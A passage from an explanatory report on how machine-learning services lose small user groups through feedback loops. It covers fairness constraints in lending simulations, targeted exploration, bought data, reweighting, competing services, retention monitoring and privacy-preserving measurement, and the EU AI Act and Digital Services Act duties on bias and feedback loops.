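| Ignores reactions | Equal opportunity | 1.13 | 3,155 |
| Ignores reactions | Equal wealth | 0.37 | 745 |
| Anticipates reactions | Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Anticipates reactions | Equal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Anticipates reactions | Equal wealth | 4.91 | 47 |

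The learner that anticipated reactions made more profit and left a smaller wealth gap under every goal. But equal opportunity hardly changed its behaviour. The learner soon approved creditworthy men and women at the same rate, so the multiplier fell to its minimum and the learner pursued almost nothing but profit. Men started out richer and applied more often, which brought them more loans and wealth. The share of women who received a loan in each period peaked at about 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%, but the learner still satisfied equal opportunity because the rule covers only people who apply.

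The equal-wealth constraint worked better because the wealth gap tended to reopen, which kept the constraint active, but it reduced profit by about a third. The results also depend on how the simulator is built. Here, the profit-seeking lender left a slightly larger wealth gap than the equal-opportunity lender, whereas D'Amour and colleagues, who used a fixed pool of applicants, found harm only from equal opportunity.

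### What a long-run constraint needs

Planning with a constraint requires some knowledge of how people will react. In most of these studies, researchers wrote the equations for these reactions themselves, as Kiyohara and colleagues did when they tested their look-ahead policy. A real service would have to estimate them, and the estimates would be worst for small groups. Even with almost 35 million listeners, the Pandora experiment did not show whether extra ads made teenagers more likely to leave.

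The learner must also be able to measure the gap, so it needs to know which group each person belongs to, at least during training. DRO doesn't need this information, but it can't guarantee that it protects any particular demographic group. Jabbari and Wang note that using sensitive characteristics may be prohibited.

To learn how people react, a system has to try things on them, and some of those trials may make the service worse. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) proposes a cautious approach that keeps statistical parity within a tolerance ε throughout, with high probability. The system first follows a policy that is fair under pessimistic assumptions. It uses the data from this period to estimate how people respond, then commits to the best policy it can find. The performance guarantee is weaker as a result, because it compares the system only with policies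 that meet a stricter tolerance of ε/4. The fairness guarantee covers only statistical parity, so the exploration could still harm people in other ways.

Fairness can appear to cost more over one round than over many. Jabbari and Wang define the *price of fairness* as the share of profit that the best fair policy gives up in the worst case. If a lender must make two groups' average scores nearly equal in a single round, the price can approach 100%, even when the groups start out almost alike. Over many rounds, it can be close to zero. Their policy lends to people whose scores are likely to rise, even if the lender loses money at first, because the lender profits once those people reach the top score.

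That result needs favourable conditions. In one version of the model, almost everyone the lender invests in must succeed each time. Scores also have a maximum, so the disadvantaged group can catch up once the other group reaches it. And nobody leaves while waiting for the benefits, whereas a service with impatient users might lose the disadvantaged group before the benefits arrive.

A fairness constraint based on the wrong reason for leaving can be satisfied in every round while the groups' shares of the population change. Suppose the lender believes that mistakes drive people away, so it equalizes error at 10% in both groups. In group A, where 60 of 100 applicants would repay, it approves 55 of them and 5 who would default. In group B, where 40 of 100 would repay, it approves 35 of them and 5 who would default. If half of all rejected applicants leave, whether or not the rejection was a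 mistake, and everyone else stays, retention is 80% in A and 70% in B. With equal numbers of new arrivals, group A eventually becomes 1.5 times the size of group B, even though the error rates are equal in every round.

Zhang and colleagues simulated similar mismatches. When people left because of one type of error, equalizing that error kept the mix steadier than equalizing total loss. When qualified and unqualified people each reacted to the errors that affected them, none of the four rules kept the mix steady.

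Mistaken assumptions about how people change can even reverse a rule's effect. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* describes a 2020 study in which acceptance could help people become better qualified or reduce their motivation to improve. A fairness rule helped when the gain in qualifications was stronger than the loss of motivation. When the loss was stronger, the researchers found that the rule should ideally be combined with measures to counteract it.

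## Collecting missing data, separate models, monitoring and law

DRO and fairness constraints change how a model learns from the data a service already has, but they can't supply data from people who have left or never joined. Developers can try to collect that data, offer groups separate models, or track departures closely enough to notice in time that a group is shrinking. European law already requires the largest platforms to look for discriminatory effects, and from December 2027 it will require some developers to limit feedback loops.

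### Exploring where the system knows least

De Pasquale and colleagues point out that when a recommender's estimate of what a user wants is very uncertain, more varied recommendations can improve its predictions and spread exposure more fairly. These estimates are usually least certain for small groups, so developers can direct the added variety to users in those groups.

Suppose a music service has never offered jazz to its older listeners and wants to know how often they would play it. If they would play it 10% of the time, the service needs about 900 trials with older listeners to measure this rate to within two percentage points. Targeted exploration would run those trials only on older listeners, whereas testing random users would take about 90,000 trials to include 900 older listeners if they make up 1% of users.

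But the burden on each person grows as the group shrinks. Among 9,000 older listeners, only one in ten would have to hear a test song. If only 90 were left, each would hear ten test songs and skip nine on average, which might drive more listeners away.

Random variety also reduces engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 users over 30 rounds and found that engagement fell as the recommender replaced more matched recommendations with random ones. The simulation assumed that people engage only with content that matches their views, so it may overstate the drop. The researchers suggest setting a minimum exposure for each kind of item, then choosing the most relevant ranking that meets it. The music service would then test jazz songs that resemble what a listener already plays.

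### Paying for data from absent groups

Exploration reaches only people who still use the service. To learn about those who have left, developers can pay people from the same group to supply recordings, ratings or text. The amount of data from the group then doesn't depend on how many of its members stay.

In the hypothetical speech service, each user supplies 20 recordings a month, so 100 non-native speakers supply 2,000. If the group shrinks to 33 people, it supplies 660, and the developers must buy 1,340 a month to make up the difference. Suppose this keeps the non-native error rate at 15%. The gap stops growing, but the group stays at 33, because at 85% retention the five arrivals each round only replace the people who leave. To return to 100 members, the group needs 95% retention, the same as native speakers, so the extra data has to improve the recognizer, not just keep it from getting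 worse.

Extra data can fix a specific fault, as Meta's team showed when it stopped its characters from answering Hindi prompts in English. The people writing those prompts were still using the service, so the result doesn't show that bought data brings back users who have left. Paid contributors may also be a poor substitute for those users, because someone reading sentences aloud in a quiet room sounds different from someone asking for directions in a car.

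### Weighting by the population the service means to serve

Developers can also correct the mix without collecting anything. They choose a target population, such as all adults in the region, and give each example the weight

*w* = group's share of the target population / group's share of the data.

In the two-number example, a target of equal shares keeps θ at 0 whatever the current mix of users, so an imbalance fades instead of growing. Unlike DRO, this method doesn't give extra weight to outliers, but it requires group labels.

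The weights become less reliable as the group shrinks. Suppose non-native speakers make up 10% of the target population, the service has 10,000 voice commands to learn from, and the recognizer misunderstands 15% of the commands from non-native speakers. In the table, the chance error is the standard error of the measured error rate for non-native speakers. The effective number, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², is roughly the size of an unweighted sample that would give equally precise averages.

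| Non-native commands in the data | Weight of each | Chance error | Effective number of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.1 points | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.6 points | 5,500 |
| 10 | 100 | 11 points | 925 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 36 points | 99 |
| 0 | None possible | – | – |

Weighting restores the non-native share to 10% in every row except the last, which has no commands to weight. But with only ten commands, there is a one-in-five chance that the recognizer got all of them right, and the group would then appear perfectly served in training. Developers can cap the weights to reduce the noise, but this shrinks the group's influence again.

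Weighting also assumes that the people who remain resemble those who left. If speakers with the strongest accents left first, the extra weight goes to people whose speech the recognizer already transcribes well.

The choice of target population can determine what the model learns. Minimizing average loss produced a change that lowered error for native speakers by one point and raised it for non-native speakers by eight. Weighting the data back to the original 10% non-native share would stop the feedback loop, but training would still produce that change and leave the original disparity. The change raises average error only if non-native speakers make up more than a ninth of the target population. If they were 10% of the first users but 15% of adults in the region, weighting to the regional figure would prevent the change.

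### Separate models and competing services

A single provider can train a separate model for each group, so it doesn't have to compromise between groups. Users could choose a version themselves, for example by selecting an accent in the settings, so the provider wouldn't have to guess which one suits them. But each model learns from less data. Starting from a shared model and specializing it, as Zhao and colleagues did with reward models, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

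Competition can produce specialized models without anyone planning it, as in the model by Dean and colleagues. One version of their rule for how users move between services is

α<sub>ij,t+1</sub> ∝ α<sub>ij,t</sub> × e<sup>−γR<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>,

where α<sub>ij</sub> is the share of group *i*'s use that goes to service *j*, R<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>j</sub>) is the group's loss there, and γ is how quickly people switch. Neither these moves nor the services' retraining can raise the total loss across all users, so the total never increases. But it counts groups in proportion to their size, and it can settle far above the lowest possible level.

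This example adapts one of theirs. Of 1,000 users, 450 want a setting of 0, 450 want 1 and 100 want 5. Loss is the squared distance, as before. The table compares a single service with two stable ways of dividing the users between two services.

| Settings on offer | Loss, 450 who want 0 | Loss, 450 who want 1 | Loss, 100 who want 5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 16.4 | 2.05 |
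| 0 and 1.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 10.7 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 and 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

When the services offer 0 and 1.73, the smallest group shares the second service with people who want 1. The group is better off than it would be with a single service, but it is still badly served. Nobody gains by switching, and neither service can lower its own users' average loss by changing its setting. If the smallest group had more than 150 members, it would pull the shared setting above 2. The people who want 1 would then move to the other service, leaving the smallest group with a service to itself. So whether competition helps a minority can depend on the minority's size.

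Dean and colleagues also allow for people who use no service. If going without is as bad as a loss of 4, the 100 people who want 5 will leave. The service they shared then moves from 1.73 to 1. Everyone who still uses a service then has a loss of zero, while the people who left would each have a loss of 16 if they returned.

In one simulation, Dean and colleagues began with 50 groups and two services, and repeatedly split a service until there were as many services as groups. Total loss fell as services were added, but loss rose for some groups. In another simulation, based on 2018 census data from California, three services predicted commuting times for six racial groups, which ranged from 1.2% to 61% of the population. Each group ended up with a single service. Dean and colleagues note that this separation may be harmful where it is important for every service to represent all groups.

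Competition has not clearly solved the problem of accents. Metzger and colleagues found gaps across many competing speech recognizers, although they reported averages, so one recognizer could still suit a particular accent. Switching is also harder in practice than in the model. People may stay with a service because their friends use it or it came with their phone.

### Tracking who leaves and why

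Developers who want to notice early that a group is shrinking need to track the model's error on each group, along with the group's activity, arrivals and departures. They should follow everyone who joined in a given month, including those who have since left, because a group's average can improve just because its worst-served members leave.

Comparing users with the eligible population can reveal groups that never started using the system. If 20% of adults in a region are non-native speakers but only 10% of users are, the group has half its expected share. The comparison doesn't explain why. For instance, older Americans' use of chatbots is low partly because some had heard nothing about them.

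A long holdout experiment can help identify the cause of departures. A random share of users keeps an older version of the model while everyone else gets the updates, and developers compare departures under the two versions within each group. The experiment may have to last more than a year, since Pandora's listeners took that long to respond fully to extra ads. During that time, people in the holdout miss any improvements.

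Declines in retention are also hard to detect in small groups. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, detecting a fall from 85% to 80% takes about 900 members of the group in each arm, and detecting a fall from 85% to 84% takes more than 20,000. A service with 100 non-native speakers could miss a serious decline, so it should not treat the lack of a significant difference as reassurance.

Interviews with people who left can suggest reasons that usage logs don't record. For example, a recognizer with a tolerable average error might still lose users because it always gets their names wrong. Knowing why people leave matters because a fairness rule that equalizes the wrong quantity may not keep the mix of users steady. But few former users may agree to talk, and those who do may be unusual, so interviews are better for finding causes than for measuring how common they are.

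### Measuring gaps without recording sensitive data

Developers can do some monitoring without recording each user's ethnicity, first language or disability, which many people would prefer not to disclose. They can pay a panel of volunteers who state their background to try the same tasks on every new version. This measures error by group but not retention. They can also track retention among the tenth of users with the highest error, which shows whether badly served people leave but not which groups they belong to.

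Another option is to guess people's groups from a proxy, as OpenAI did when it used first names to estimate the share of women among ChatGPT's users. Wrong guesses make gaps look smaller. Suppose a service has 900 native and 100 non-native speakers, and a proxy classifies 80% of each group correctly. It labels 260 people as non-native, but only 80 of them are. If true retention is 95% for native speakers and 85% for non-native speakers, measured retention is 94.7% for those labelled native and 91.9% for those labelled non-native, so the 10-point gap appears to be 2.8 points.

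Developers can correct for this if they know how often the proxy is wrong. They can also build a known error rate into a survey, a technique called *randomized response*. Each user privately tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and otherwise answers yes or no according to a second toss. On average, three-quarters of the answers are true, but nobody can tell which ones. The developers can still estimate each group's retention, though they need a larger sample than if everyone answered truthfully.

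Where these methods fall short, EU law permits limited use of the sensitive data itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new Article 4a lets developers of any AI system process data such as ethnic origin or health when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". For most systems, the article permits this processing but does not require it.

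Developers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The deletion rule could make it hard to follow a group that shrinks over several years. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies had asked for strict limits while the law was being negotiated.

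### What EU law requires

The AI Act's rule on feedback loops, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove or minimize the risk that biased outputs will affect the data these systems later learn from, and must take measures against any loops that remain.

High-risk systems include those for credit scoring, hiring and school admissions (Annex III) and safety components of regulated products such as toys and lifts (Annex I). Ordinary music recommenders and general-purpose chatbots are not listed. The rule therefore covers lenders like those in many fairness simulations, but few of the services that learn from clicks and conversations.

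The amending regulation postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for those under Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. If routine retraining doesn't count as a significant change, a private lender could launch a system before December 2027 and let it keep learning without ever having to comply with Article 15.

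Article 15 also leaves open what counts as a feedback loop. If a lending model's rejections discourage a group from applying, its outputs have arguably influenced its inputs, but the article doesn't mention people who leave. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in the article and interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. The slow loss of a small group might not disrupt average performance.

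Technical standards could settle such questions, but most are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonized standard, on quality management.

Recommenders on very large online platforms and search engines come under a different law, the European Union's Digital Services Act, or *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022). Article 34 requires the companies that run these services to assess the systemic risks from them, including from their algorithms, at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact. The assessment must cover effects on fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks, which can include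 testing and adapting recommenders, as PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains.

Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires these services to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. This may not help minorities, because a feed ranked by overall popularity, for example, would mostly reflect the majority's tastes.

The threshold for these duties is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI declared that ChatGPT had reached this level, and on August 31, 2026 the Commission designated it a very large search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function,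 which has 159.1 million users. They expect the Commission's supervision to answer many of the questions the designation raises. One of these may be how far the duties extend to a model that OpenAI also trains on conversations unrelated to search.

Risk assessments under the act have so far revealed little about which users leave. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that the first round of assessments largely neglected the role of platform design and was vague about data, metrics and methods. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticizes the first annual overview by the board of European regulators for not identifying good practices or assessing whether platforms comply.

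The social network X reported "self-censorship" among users who suffer abuse, according to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*. People who post less because of abuse also supply less data, even if they keep their accounts. Measuring this by group would require consistent metrics like those the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends, but neither Article 34 nor Article 15 specifically requires companies to publish error or retention rates for each group.
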